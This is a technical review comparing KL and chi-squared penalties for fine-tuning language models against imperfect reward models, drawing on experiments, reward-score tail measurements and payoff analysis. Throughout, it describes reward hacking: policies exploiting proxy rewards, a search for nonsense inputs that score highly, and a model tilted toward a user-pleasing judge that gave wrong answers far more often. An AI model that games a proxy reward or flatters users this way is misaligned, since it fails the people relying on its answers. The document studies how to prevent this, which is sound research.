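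Linear weights also do little about errors on common outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) includes exact calculations for a policy with five outputs and two proxies. One proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs. As an optimizer with an entropy penalty optimizes this proxy more strongly, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. The other proxy's largest error is on an output that is already common, and the true reward falls from the start. Since the exponential and linear rules agree for small changes, switching to a chi-squared penalty wouldn't prevent that initial fall.

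Whether linear reweighting helps also depends on the number of alternative outputs. Dandapanthula and colleagues tested a language model on trivia questions after the user had expressed belief in a wrong answer, and restricted it to two answers per question, the correct one and the user's. The model originally chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Exponential tilting towards a judge that rewarded agreement with the user raised this to 37.7%. With only two possible answers, the KL divergence on each question determines how far a policy has shifted towards the user's answer, so linear weights with the same KL on each question would have given the same probabilities. In the exploit example, the linear rule had good honest outputs to promote instead.

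Labels did help on the trivia questions. Dandapanthula and colleagues replaced the judge's scores with true ones wherever they had a label, then repeated the tilting. After they labeled 256 answers drawn from the original model, which were seldom wrong, the error rate was still above 33%. Labeling 256 answers from their envelope distribution, where half the answers were wrong, reduced it to 2.1%.

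## Experiments that compare KL and chi-squared penalties

In the Gaussian calculation, the linear rule loses 7% to 10% of the true gain at matched KL over most of the useful range. None of the experiments below measures that loss. In three of them, researchers trained policies under both penalties, but compared them at equal coefficients or at the best coefficient for each, rather than at matched KL. The chi-squared penalty usually did at least as well as the KL penalty. But the tails of the proxies' errors were unknown, and a 10% loss would be hard to distinguish from the variation between repeated runs.

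### Raising proxy scores to a power

Zhang and colleagues come closest to the test this question needs because they varied only the tail of the proxy reward. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B on chat data, then trained it with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to each prompt and favours those that score above the rest of the group. A reward model with 0.5 billion parameters supplied the proxy reward. A stronger one with 1.7 billion parameters, which was not used in training, stood in for the true value. Runs lasted up to 1,500 steps, with an evaluation on 128 held-out prompts every ten steps.

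Zhang and colleagues used the Rényi divergence as the penalty, with orders from 1 (KL) to 10. To control how heavy the tail was, they standardized the proxy scores and raised their absolute values to the power 1, 6, 8 or 10, keeping the sign. This leaves the ranking of responses unchanged but spreads out the extreme scores. At power 8, a score of 2 standard deviations becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561.

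At powers above 1, the proxy reward kept rising under the KL penalty, while the true reward rose and then collapsed. With orders of 2 and above, the true reward typically rose and then levelled off.

The runs at power 1 are the light-tailed test. Zhang and colleagues plot the results as curves but give no numbers comparing order 1 with order 2. They describe a collapse under KL only for powers above 1, and call the higher orders stable at every power. So both penalties seem to have avoided a collapse when the scores were light-tailed, but it is unclear which reached the higher true reward.

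Exact figures would not settle the question either, because every run used a coefficient of 1. Suppose that value and error are independent Gaussians and the score has standard deviation 1. The KL penalty then raises the average score by 1.00, at 0.50 nats. The order-2 penalty is log(1 + chi-squared), which always rises with chi-squared, so the best weights are linear. Its slope is 1/(1 + chi-squared), so it acts like the chi-squared penalty with

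b = 2/(1 + chi-squared).

For the linear rule, the Gaussian formulas reduce this condition to m − t = 2, where m is again the proxy gain and t is the threshold. The solution is t = −1.34, which gives a proxy gain of 0.66 at a KL divergence of 0.26 nats.

The order-2 policy therefore has 34% less true gain than the KL policy, but it has also used only about half as much KL. An exponential policy at 0.26 nats would gain 0.73, so the loss at matched KL is 9%. Anyone who compared the final rewards at power 1 directly would overstate the cost of linear weights almost fourfold. (GRPO in its usual form also rescales the rewards within each group, so real runs won't follow these numbers exactly.)

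The logarithm matters even more when the policy moves far from the reference policy. A policy that always gives a response the reference policy gives once in a million attempts has a chi-squared divergence of about a million. Its Rényi divergence is log(1,000,000), or 13.8, at every order, including order 1. With a fixed coefficient, the order-2 Rényi penalty is therefore much weaker than a chi-squared penalty.

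At power 8, a response scoring 3 standard deviations above the mean receives a reward of 6,561. A policy that produced only this response would incur a penalty of perhaps a few hundred nats if the response had 128 tokens, the maximum length in these runs. Under the objective as written, the reward outweighs either penalty. The steadier results at higher orders probably come from how training proceeds under each penalty, and longer runs might have ended differently.

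Zhang and colleagues also tested another source of heavy tails, random noise from a Weibull distribution, but only for orders 2 to 10, so the experiment doesn't include a comparison with KL. The noise averages zero for every response, so a policy can't raise its expected reward by favoring responses with large errors. The experiment tests whether training still works when rewards are noisy, and it did in the higher-order runs.

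### Four simulated tasks and a language model

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in 2024 on five tasks with known ways to cheat:

- In traffic control, the policy drives some of the cars merging onto a highway. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is based on commute time. A cheating policy blocks the on-ramp so that traffic on the highway moves faster.
- In pandemic mitigation, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost.
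- In glucose monitoring, the policy gives insulin to a simulated patient. The true reward measures health risk, while the proxy gives priority to the cost of insulin.
- In a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes. Standing in a sprinkler makes all of them look watered.
- In the language-model task, a reward model with 70 million parameters scores the answers of a 1.4-billion-parameter model. A reward model with 8 billion parameters supplies the true reward.

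They trained five runs for each penalty and coefficient, and report the median true reward at the best coefficient. The penalty compared either the policies' choices of action within each situation or their occupancy, which also counts how often each policy reaches the situation. (The two coincide for the language model.)

| Task | Reference policy | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
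|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same | same |

When the penalties compare actions, KL is slightly ahead on three tasks and chi-squared on two. When they compare occupancy, chi-squared leads on all four tasks where occupancy is a separate measure. When they compare only the situations reached, without the actions, the results are split, and KL gets the best pandemic score (−10.24, against −10.68 for chi-squared). In the glucose task, the choice between actions and occupancy matters far more than the choice of divergence. Moving from actions to occupancy improves the KL result by 24.5, and then switching to chi-squared improves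 it by another 1.3.

The gap is largest in the gridworld, although the table overstates it. In the full results, a KL occupancy run at a different coefficient has a median of 7.32, which is better than the 6.86 that Laidlaw and colleagues give as the best but still well below the chi-squared result.

The language model improved on the reference policy by 0.57 with the chi-squared penalty and by 0.44 with the KL penalty. The standard deviation across the five KL runs was 0.27, so the difference of 0.13 could easily be chance. Laidlaw and colleagues also had another language model, GPT-4o mini, compare the trained policies' answers with the reference policy's. The median win rate was 52.8% with chi-squared and 51.5% with KL. The best runs were nearly equal, at 54.0% and 53.8%, but one KL run ended in reward hacking and won only 11.9% of the time.

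The clearest difference is in how the result depends on the coefficient.

| Coefficient | True reward, KL | True reward, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00008 | 8.80 | 9.20 |
| 0.00025 | 9.48 | 14.05 |
| 0.0008 | 8.84 | 16.94 |
| 0.0025 | 14.22 | 16.84 |
| 0.008 | 12.73 | 16.71 |
| 0.025 | 16.81 | 16.59 |
| 0.08 | 16.52 | 16.43 |
| 0.25 | 16.33 | 16.22 |
| 0.8 | 16.25 | 16.13 |

The chi-squared penalty beats the reference policy's 16.37 at five coefficients spanning a factor of 100, while the KL penalty beats it at only two, about a factor of three apart. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best coefficient using the true reward, which a developer normally can't see. A developer who has to guess the coefficient is much more likely to pick a good one with chi-squared.

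At the four largest coefficients, where the policy doesn't collapse under either penalty, true reward is about 0.1 to 0.2 higher with the KL penalty than with chi-squared. The Gaussian calculation also predicts higher true reward with the KL penalty at equal coefficients. The tables don't include the policies' KL divergences, so they can't show whether the KL penalty would still do better at equal KL divergence.

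The tuning advantage does not appear in every task. In the glucose task, the KL and chi-squared occupancy penalties both beat the reference policy over a fivefold range of coefficients. In the gridworld, the KL occupancy penalty beats the reference policy over a 200-fold range, but yields lower rewards than the chi-squared penalty.

### What the training code penalizes

The exact penalty in these experiments is less certain than its name suggests. For the language model, Laidlaw and colleagues added a term to the training loss for each sampled response. With w as the density ratio, the terms were

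KL: log w + 1/w − 1

chi-squared: w + 1/w − 2.

Averaged over the new policy's responses, these terms equal the two divergences. But training follows the gradient of the loss, and changing the policy also changes which responses it produces. If the code differentiates only the terms themselves and ignores this effect, their average gradients are those of different penalties. The first term then penalizes the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference policy to the new one. The second penalizes half the chi-squared divergence plus the same reversed KL.

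The reversed KL penalises rare exploits only weakly. For the response whose probability rose from one in a million to one in a hundred, it is 0.01 nats, against 0.08 for the ordinary KL divergence. If the code worked this way, the KL runs had less protection against such exploits than an ordinary KL penalty would give, and the comparison was biased towards chi-squared.

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports experiments in which one common but incorrect implementation of the KL penalty enforced no penalty, whatever the coefficient.

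In the simulated tasks, the problem is instead that Laidlaw and colleagues trimmed the largest density ratios, which makes the two penalties more alike. They estimated the density ratio with a second neural network, clipped its contribution to the reward, and discarded the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating the chi-squared divergence. They found these steps necessary for stable training.

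To test how much the quality of this estimate matters, Liu and colleagues reran the chi-squared occupancy method on the same kinds of task, once with the original training schedule for the second network and once with a much longer one. The longer schedule cut the gain over the reference policy by 39% in traffic control and 36% in the gridworld. It helped in the other two simulated tasks, and in pandemic mitigation it raised the result from below the reference policy to above it. A more faithful chi-squared penalty can therefore substantially reduce true reward, but these results don't separate the effect of the weights' shape from the effect of how far the policy moved.

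The two papers also report different results for the gridworld. At a coefficient of 0.05, Laidlaw and colleagues report a true reward of 7.99, and Liu and colleagues report 0.46. Their reference policies score almost the same (5.86 and 5.96), so the gap must come from differences in training or implementation.

Liu and colleagues did not run KL-penalized training. They mainly compared the chi-squared method with training on their exact worst-case bound. In the language-model task, the chi-squared method gained 0.54 in true reward over the reference policy and the worst-case method gained 0.35. The worst-case reward was −1.84 with the chi-squared method and −0.10 with the worst-case method, in standard deviations of the true reward under the reference policy. For a single prompt, linear weights are optimal for both objectives, so in theory the methods differ only in how far they move the policy.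 The worst-case method's 35% lower gain is then mostly due to stopping earlier, which also accounted for most of the loss when a developer relied on the guarantee.

### Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

In the experiments described so far, the policy generates new responses during training. Huang and colleagues studied offline training, which uses a fixed set of human comparisons. The standard offline method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains no separate reward model. It treats b log w as the reward, which is the relation between score and weight under a KL penalty. Huang and colleagues replaced log w with w + log w, the corresponding relation for their mixture of chi-squared and KL penalties, and called the result chi-squared preference optimization.

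They trained a model with 1 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won against a baseline, averaged over three runs, with standard errors. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Coefficient | Epochs | Chi-squared mixture | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
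| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

With the standard settings (a coefficient of 0.05 and one epoch), DPO and the mixture perform equally well. More training or a smaller coefficient hurts DPO badly and the mixture much less. As in the language-model results of Laidlaw and colleagues, the chi-squared term reduces the harm from a badly chosen setting.

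But the mixture is again a stronger penalty than KL at the same coefficient. The slope of w + log w is 1 + w times the slope of log w, so the mixture is twice as strong near w = 1 and 11 times as strong at w = 10. Huang and colleagues measured a much lower KL divergence for the mixture at the same coefficient. They didn't test DPO with coefficients above 0.05, so it's unknown how much of the advantage a stronger KL penalty would have matched.

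The best results for each method show no loss from the chi-squared term, but their standard errors are 1.3 and 2.1 percentage points, so a small loss is as possible as a small benefit. The reward error here comes from fitting a limited number of comparisons, and the experiment doesn't show how heavy the error's tail is. Both this experiment and that of Laidlaw and colleagues are from 2024, and today's policies are far larger.

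### Plotting reward against KL

A matched comparison needs a curve for each penalty, plotting reward against the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) draws such curves to compare two algorithms that both use a KL penalty. It varies the penalty coefficient and plots each final policy's reward-model score against its KL divergence. The two curves nearly coincide on a summarization task and a dialogue task. The same procedure would work for comparing KL and chi-squared penalties, with a separate measure of true reward in place of the reward model's score.

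*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* compares penalties on the two directions of the KL divergence by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems, with a reward for matching the correct answer. Both penalties produced similar curves of training reward against KL. The paper suggests that this is because the policies stayed close to the reference, where different divergences behave alike.

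Another explanation is that the reward takes only two values, right and wrong. As with the two-answer trivia questions, the choice of penalty then can't change the trade-off on any one problem, only how the total KL is divided among problems. An experiment therefore has to use graded scores to detect a loss from linear weights.

### A design that would measure the loss

The version that takes the least compute involves no training. A researcher could draw 10,000 responses to each of 200 prompts from a reference policy and treat a strong reward model's scores as the true rewards. Adding independent Gaussian noise to each score gives a proxy reward with light-tailed error. For each prompt, the researcher would then solve for exponential and linear weights that have the same KL divergence, and compare the average true reward under the two sets of weights.

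If value and error are both Gaussian with equal variance, the exponential rule should beat the linear rule by 0.13σ_V at 2.2 nats. The 10,000 responses are then about as informative as 128 direct samples from the exponential policy or 920 from the linear one. Averaging over 200 prompts would bring the standard error below 0.01σ_V, so the difference would be easy to detect. Repeating the calculation with exponential and Pareto errors would show how the ranking changes with the tail. Because the researcher chooses everything except the true values, any departure from the predicted 9% under Gaussian error would come from the shape of their distribution.

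Experiments that train a policy are harder to design, because a random error attached to each response has no pattern for a neural network to learn. Training would mostly improve the true value instead, which would make both penalties look better than they are. The error has to depend on something the policy can learn to produce, as in the experiment by Kwa and colleagues that rewarded the word "the".

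One option is to build the error from a harmless feature, such as the share of words that start with a certain letter, by converting each response's rank on that feature to the matching value of a Gaussian. The error then has a Gaussian tail under the reference policy. With a million reference responses, the conversion reaches about 4.75 standard deviations, and more extreme responses would be capped at that value. The researcher would also have to check that the feature is independent of the true value. Too many words starting with "s" make a response worse, and from that point the error is no longer independent.

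The experiment has to test each penalty at several coefficients, with several runs per coefficient, and measure the KL divergence of every final policy. The chi-squared divergence has to be computed over whole responses, because averaging it over tokens would give a different penalty. Unlike KL, which adds up over tokens, chi-squared compounds. If each of 100 tokens independently has a chi-squared divergence of 0.05, the whole response has a KL divergence of about 2.4 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about 130.

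The evaluation also has to be larger than usual. With one response to each of 128 prompts, the number of prompts Zhang and colleagues used, the difference between two policies has a standard error of about 0.125σ_V, nearly as large as the expected loss. About 2,200 responses per policy would reduce it to 0.03σ_V. Variation between training runs adds further error. In the language-model runs of Laidlaw and colleagues, the standard deviation between runs was 0.07 for chi-squared and 0.27 for KL, while 10% of the KL penalty's gain would be 0.04.

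## What measurements say about the tails of reward models

The true gain that the linear rule gives up depends on the tails of the true value and the error. Several groups have measured the scores of real reward models on ordinary responses and mostly found light upper tails, often close to Gaussian. But most of them measured scores rather than errors, and none could observe outputs much rarer than one in 30,000.

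### Reading a tail from a sample

Kwa and colleagues made the first of these measurements in 2024, using three standard tools. A normal probability plot shows each score against the value expected at its rank in a Gaussian sample. Gaussian scores fall on a straight line, and a heavier upper tail bends the right-hand end upward. An exponential probability plot makes the same comparison with an exponential sample. Its curve bends downward if the tail is lighter than exponential, and its slope keeps increasing if the tail is heavy.

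The Hill estimator gives a number instead of a picture. It takes the k highest scores and averages the logarithm of each score's ratio to the next score down the list, the (k+1)th:

H = average of log(Uᵢ / Uₖ₊₁) over the top k scores.

For a Pareto tail, H estimates one divided by the exponent. Analysts plot H against k and look for a range where it stays roughly constant. The table gives the large-sample value of H for distributions with known tails.

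| Distribution | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Exponential, with 10 added to every score | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Lognormal | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Pareto, exponent 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The Hill estimate stays constant only for a Pareto tail. For a lognormal tail it keeps falling, as it does for light tails, even though lognormal errors are heavy-tailed enough to make a KL penalty fail. A Hill plot that never levels off is therefore evidence against a Pareto tail but not against a lognormal one.

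The estimate also changes when a constant is added to every score. The quantity that it is meant to estimate, the extreme value index, does not, as *A Location-Invariant Estimator of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2026) points out. This is awkward for reward models, because training on comparisons fixes only the differences between scores and leaves the zero point arbitrary. (Even a perfect estimate of the index wouldn't settle the matter. It is zero for the Gaussian, the exponential and the lognormal alike.)

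### The 2024 measurements

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 7B-chat.

The Pythia scores were close to Gaussian. Starling's scores for the Llama texts were also close to Gaussian, with a slight excess of low scores. On those texts, the exponential plot bent downward and the Hill estimate did not stabilize. Both results are consistent with a light tail.

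Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Their upper tail was heavier than Gaussian, but the exponential plot had an outlier and was consistent with either a light or a heavy tail. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of its range and fluctuated elsewhere. An estimate of 0.20 would imply a Pareto tail with exponent 5, but an exponential distribution gives nearly the same estimate at the top 1%. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the Llama texts because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than random tokens. That seems right, but it means the main evidence comes from one reward model and one sample.

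### Newer reward models

Li, Qian and Mou examined a more recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026). They had a small Llama model complete partial answers to competition mathematics problems, 5,000 times each, and fitted a Gaussian curve to the top 20% of the reward scores. The fits in their two main examples had R² values of 0.9957 and 0.9989, although the full distributions were skewed. Nine further cases looked similar.

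An R² near 1 is weak evidence of a Gaussian tail by itself, because two sorted lists always correlate strongly. An exactly exponential tail would reach about 0.98 on the same test. The reported values are higher, so these tails do look Gaussian and not merely light. However, the scores come from completions of one partial answer. Scores have different averages and spreads after different openings, so the scores for a whole prompt could have a heavier tail.

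Aouad and colleagues chose four prompts without looking at the scores, then plotted the scores of 8,192 responses to each. They scored the responses with their large judge model, which stands in for the true value in their experiments, and found that the distribution within a prompt is not always Gaussian. Zhang and colleagues state that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they had to transform the scores to create heavy tails for their training runs. Some methods assume a light tail. For example, *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) fits an exponential curve to the upper half of the exponentiated rewards, which implies that the rewards themselves have a lighter tail than a Gaussian.

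Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, gives reasons to distrust any single estimate. Zhou studied toxicity scores, not rewards, but the problems carry over:

- With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the tail index from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts the two values were 0.907 and 0.916.
- The toxicity scores were probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, yet the estimated indices were between 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean extremely heavy tails. After a logit transformation removed the ceiling, they were between −0.18 and 0.
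- Changing the cut-off for what counts as the tail moved the estimate for a single model by 0.1 to 0.2, enough to create an apparent difference between two models at one cut-off.

The rewards that Kwa and colleagues measured have no such ceiling, so Zhou considers their conclusion compatible with the corrected results. But Kwa and colleagues did not test whether their estimates were stable across cut-offs.

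### From scores to errors

These measurements describe the proxy reward U, but the theorems about KL penalties concern the error X. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed U is strong evidence of a light-tailed X. If X occasionally took huge values, U would too, unless the true reward V was hugely negative on the same outputs, which they consider unusual.

Heavy-tailed errors are less unusual alongside light-tailed scores if some outputs do serious harm. A response that reads well and scores 3 but has a true value of −1,000 has an error of 1,003, and that error would not show up in the distribution of scores. Light-tailed scores therefore rule out enormous overestimates of ordinary responses, but not high scores for disastrous ones.

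Tasks with checkable answers allow a more direct measurement. If right answers have V = 1 and wrong ones V = 0, the score of a wrong answer is its error. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, separate the scores in this way. They show that if both groups have Gaussian scores, best-of-n sampling eventually favours whichever group has the larger spread, even if its average is lower. The reversal comes at roughly

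n = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

Suppose right answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones, and the wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1. The reversal comes at about n = 270,000 if the standard deviation for right answers is 0.8, but at about n = 260 if it is 0.7. A small difference in spread, which no test for heavy tails would detect, can therefore change the reversal point by a factor of about 1,000.

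We can apply the same numbers to the two penalties. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers are right, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Exponential tilting raises the share of right answers to at most 73%, and linear reweighting to at most 77%. Weakening the penalty beyond the point where each share peaks lowers it. The linear rule has the higher peak even though every distribution is Gaussian. Yano and colleagues report that experiments with real reward-model scores were consistent with their theory.

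*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) measures the average true value at each rank of the score, which is still closer to what determines the loss. If that average falls among the highest-ranked responses, harder selection makes the results worse. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics collections, and four reward models scored them. None of the reward models showed a statistically supported decline when given both the question and the answer, but one did when given only the answer. In that case, the accuracy of its selected answers on the harder collection peaked at best-of-4 and was 6 percentage points lower at best-of-256.

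They also analysed public pools of 32 responses per prompt, covering five tasks and several reward models. Declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. The linear rule's protection would therefore have helped little on most of these tasks, at least within the best 1 in 32 responses. To examine the errors themselves, Gui and colleagues suggest plotting the logarithm of the share of low-value responses that score above each level. The line is straight for an exponential tail, steepens for a Gaussian one and flattens for a heavy one.

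### Outputs that only a search finds

Random samples rarely contain the outputs that a strong optimizer would find, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for them with an algorithm that changed tokens step by step to raise Starling's score. The highest-scoring input it found scored 2.24, compared with a baseline of 0.33 for Llama, and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama.

A policy that produced this input 1% of the time and otherwise copied Llama would have a KL divergence of

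0.01 × (1,340 − 4.6) = 13.35 nats

and would gain 0.01 × (2.24 − 0.33) = 0.019 in score. (The paper prints 0.026, but its own subtraction gives 0.019.) That is a terrible bargain. With 13.35 nats, a policy could instead produce only the highest-scoring one in 630,000 of Llama's texts.

However, the calculation covers only one string. The tail depends on the combined probability of all outputs that score as highly, which could be far greater. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they searched a tiny part of the space and that a stronger method might find a heavier tail.

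Zhang and colleagues did find reward-model scores with an upper tail clearly heavier than Gaussian when they used reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty, to train a policy to exploit a frozen reward model. They did not require the policy's output to make sense. The tail was lighter under a Rényi penalty of order 2, which is a function of the chi-squared divergence, and lighter still at order 4. Scores from a separate reward model, not used in training, rose and then fell under the KL penalty, but rose and levelled off under the two Rényi penalties.

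Their evidence about the tail is a plot of the average of exp(tU) against its value for a standard Gaussian, exp(t²/2). Faster growth than the Gaussian's does not establish a heavy tail in the strict sense. For example, a variable that equals 7 with probability 2% and −1/7 otherwise is bounded, with mean 0 and variance 1, but its average of exp(tU) at t = 1 is 22.8, against 1.6 for the Gaussian. A policy that has learned one successful exploit and uses it occasionally would produce the same pattern.

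The scored outputs also come from the trained policy, whereas both penalties depend on how often the reference policy produces them. The experiment does show that a reward model can look harmless on ordinary text and still give very high scores to nonsense. Predicting whether a KL penalty would keep a policy away from that nonsense also requires knowing how likely the nonsense is under the reference policy, which Kwa and colleagues recorded for their search.

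### How large a KL budget the samples cover

A sample of n responses contains almost no information about outputs rarer than one in n, so a measurement is relevant only for KL budgets up to roughly log n. A policy that keeps only the top fraction p of the reference policy's outputs has a KL divergence of log(1/p) from the reference, which equals log n when p = 1/n.

| Measurement | Responses per distribution | log n (nats) |
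|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, random tokens | 30,000 | 10.3 |
| Kwa and colleagues, Llama texts | 16,000 | 9.7 |
| Aouad and colleagues | 8,192 | 9.0 |
| Li and colleagues | 5,000 | 8.5 |
| Gui and colleagues, mathematics | 256 | 5.5 |
| Gui and colleagues, public pools | 32 | 3.5 |

By this heuristic, the 16,000 Llama texts are informative about budgets below roughly 9.7 nats, including the range where the Gaussian loss is 7% to 10%.

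That figure is generous, because if the scores are Gaussian, an exponentially tilted policy at 7.4 nats already produces half its outputs above the level that the reference policy exceeds once in 16,000 attempts. Estimating the shape of a tail also takes many more observations than observing its most extreme values. The top 1% of 16,000 texts is 160 texts, which corresponds to 4.6 nats. By the formula Zhou uses, the standard error of the tail index with 160 observations is about 0.08, so a true index of zero would be hard to distinguish from one of 0.15.

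The heuristic also assumes that a policy uses its KL budget evenly. As the Pareto examples showed, outputs that the reference policy produces once in a billion attempts can matter at just 0.15 nats. No sample of realistic size could rule out such outputs with enormous errors. Gui and colleagues prove a firmer result for best-of-N sampling, which can make any output at most N times as common. If two reward models differ only in how they rank the top 1/16,000 of responses, the true values they achieve at N = 100 differ by at most 0.6% of the range of V.

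For other policies, the chi-squared limit on rare abilities also applies to the unmeasured tail. A policy at a chi-squared divergence of 79 can produce outputs that score above everything in a sample of 16,000 at most 7% of the time, whereas the corresponding KL divergence of 4.16 nats allows them about half the time.

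## Choosing a penalty when the error tail is unknown

If a developer can't measure the error tail, the sensible choice of penalty depends on how likely damaging errors are and on what each penalty gains or loses if they exist. The earlier example with 1% exploits lets us put numbers on both.

### A payoff table

Suppose the developer trains to a KL target of 0.17 nats. Kwa and colleagues note that developers often adjust the KL coefficient during training to stay near such a target. In one possible case, the proxy is harmless because U = V, and both are standard Gaussian. In another, 1% of the reference policy's outputs are exploits with a proxy reward of 5 and a true reward of −5. The formulas from the earlier sections give the gain in true reward for each case.

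| | Exponential rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless proxy | 0.583 | 0.537 |
| 1% exploits | 0.082 | 0.370 |

The linear rule gives up 0.046 of true reward if the proxy is harmless and avoids losing 0.29 if there are exploits. If p is the probability of exploits, the linear rule does better in expectation when 0.29p exceeds 0.046(1 − p), or when p is above about 14%.

This threshold doesn't depend much on the KL target, staying between about 8% and 16% at the six divergences in the earlier exploit table (0.07 to 3.98 nats). It depends much more on how bad the exploits are. If they are worthless (V = 0) instead of harmful, the linear rule saves only 0.10 at 0.17 nats, and the threshold rises to nearly a third.

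The linear rule also lets a developer who is worried about exploits train further. Suppose there is a 50% chance of exploits, and the developer can pick any of those six divergences. The exponential rule's highest expected gain is 0.38, at 0.40 nats. The linear rule's highest expected gain is 0.93, at 2.07 nats, and all of it comes from the case where the proxy is harmless.

Developers who don't want to put a probability on exploits can use minimax regret instead. The regret of a choice is how far it falls short of the better choice in the case that turns out to be true, and minimax regret means picking the choice whose largest regret is smallest. The exponential rule's largest regret is 0.29 and the linear rule's is 0.046, so the linear rule is the minimax regret choice.

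### When the rare outputs deserve their scores

These results depend on very high scores being either absent or false. Now suppose that one output in 10,000 scores 20 and the rest have accurate, standard Gaussian scores. The developer doesn't know whether the rare outputs are really worth 20 or worth nothing. At 0.17 nats, the gains are as follows.

| | Exponential rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|
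| Rare outputs are worth 20 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Rare outputs are worth 0 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

The exponential rule raises the rare outputs from 0.01% to 2.8% of the total, and the linear rule raises them to only 0.12%. If they are real discoveries, the linear rule gives up 0.28, a third of the available gain. If they are worthless, it saves slightly less than that. Minimax regret now narrowly favours the exponential rule, and on expected gain the linear rule wins only if the rare outputs are more likely than not to be worthless. (If they might be worth −20, the linear rule is ahead again, because the exponential rule would then gain −0.28 and the linear rule 0.51.)

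When the true value is heavy-tailed, there is no limit to how much of it the linear rule can give up. In the earlier Pareto case, the linear rule gained 0.65 at 0.15 nats, while a policy that moved 1% of its probability onto outputs worth more than 1,000 gained about 15. Given that difference, a developer would need to be about 98% sure of exploits before choosing the linear rule for the 0.29 loss it would prevent. Few developers could find outputs that rare, but the example shows how strongly the choice depends on the true value's tail.

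We can't use minimax regret to choose between the linear and exponential rules without first deciding how good or bad a one-in-a-million output could plausibly be. Otherwise, regret has no upper limit under either rule, because it keeps growing under the linear rule as the discoveries get better and under the exponential rule as the exploits get worse.

### The same dispute in model risk

Risk analysts in finance and insurance have faced a similar problem for longer. An analyst who doesn't fully trust a reference model of losses calculates the highest average loss under any model within a fixed divergence of it. The mathematics is the same as for a trained policy. The reference model corresponds to the reference policy, the loss to the score, and the worst-case model to the policy that an optimizer would find.

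In *What's in a ball?*, Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015) studied which alternative models each divergence allows. They divided reference models into light-tailed models such as the Gaussian and exponential, power laws such as the Pareto, and an intermediate class that includes the lognormal.

KL works well for light-tailed reference models. If the reference model is exponential, almost any alternative with a finite mean has a finite KL divergence from it, including many power laws. If it is Gaussian, the alternative also needs a finite variance. But if the reference model is lognormal or Pareto, even the smallest KL limit allows models with an infinite average loss, so the worst case is infinite and the analysis is uninformative. This result resembles the theorem of Kwa and colleagues about heavy-tailed rewards, but it came nine years earlier, in another field.

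Polynomial divergences, which include chi-squared, have the opposite problem. A chi-squared limit around a Gaussian allows other Gaussians with less than twice the variance, but no distribution with an exponential or heavier tail. A limit around a lognormal allows no power laws. The chi-squared limit works well only when the reference model is a power law. For example, around a Pareto model with exponent 3, it allows Pareto models with any exponent above 1.5. Kruse and colleagues conclude that polynomial divergences are too restrictive for light and intermediate tails and that KL is too permissive for intermediate and heavy ones.

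Being "too restrictive" has different consequences for a developer than for an analyst. An analyst who leaves out heavier-tailed models may underestimate a real danger, because the true losses could follow one of them, whereas a developer who excludes some policies loses only what those policies would have gained. For Gaussian scores, that loss is at most 10.6% at matched KL, even though the set of excluded policies is enormous. The objection to KL applies more strongly to a developer, because an optimizer searches for the policies that a permissive limit allows.

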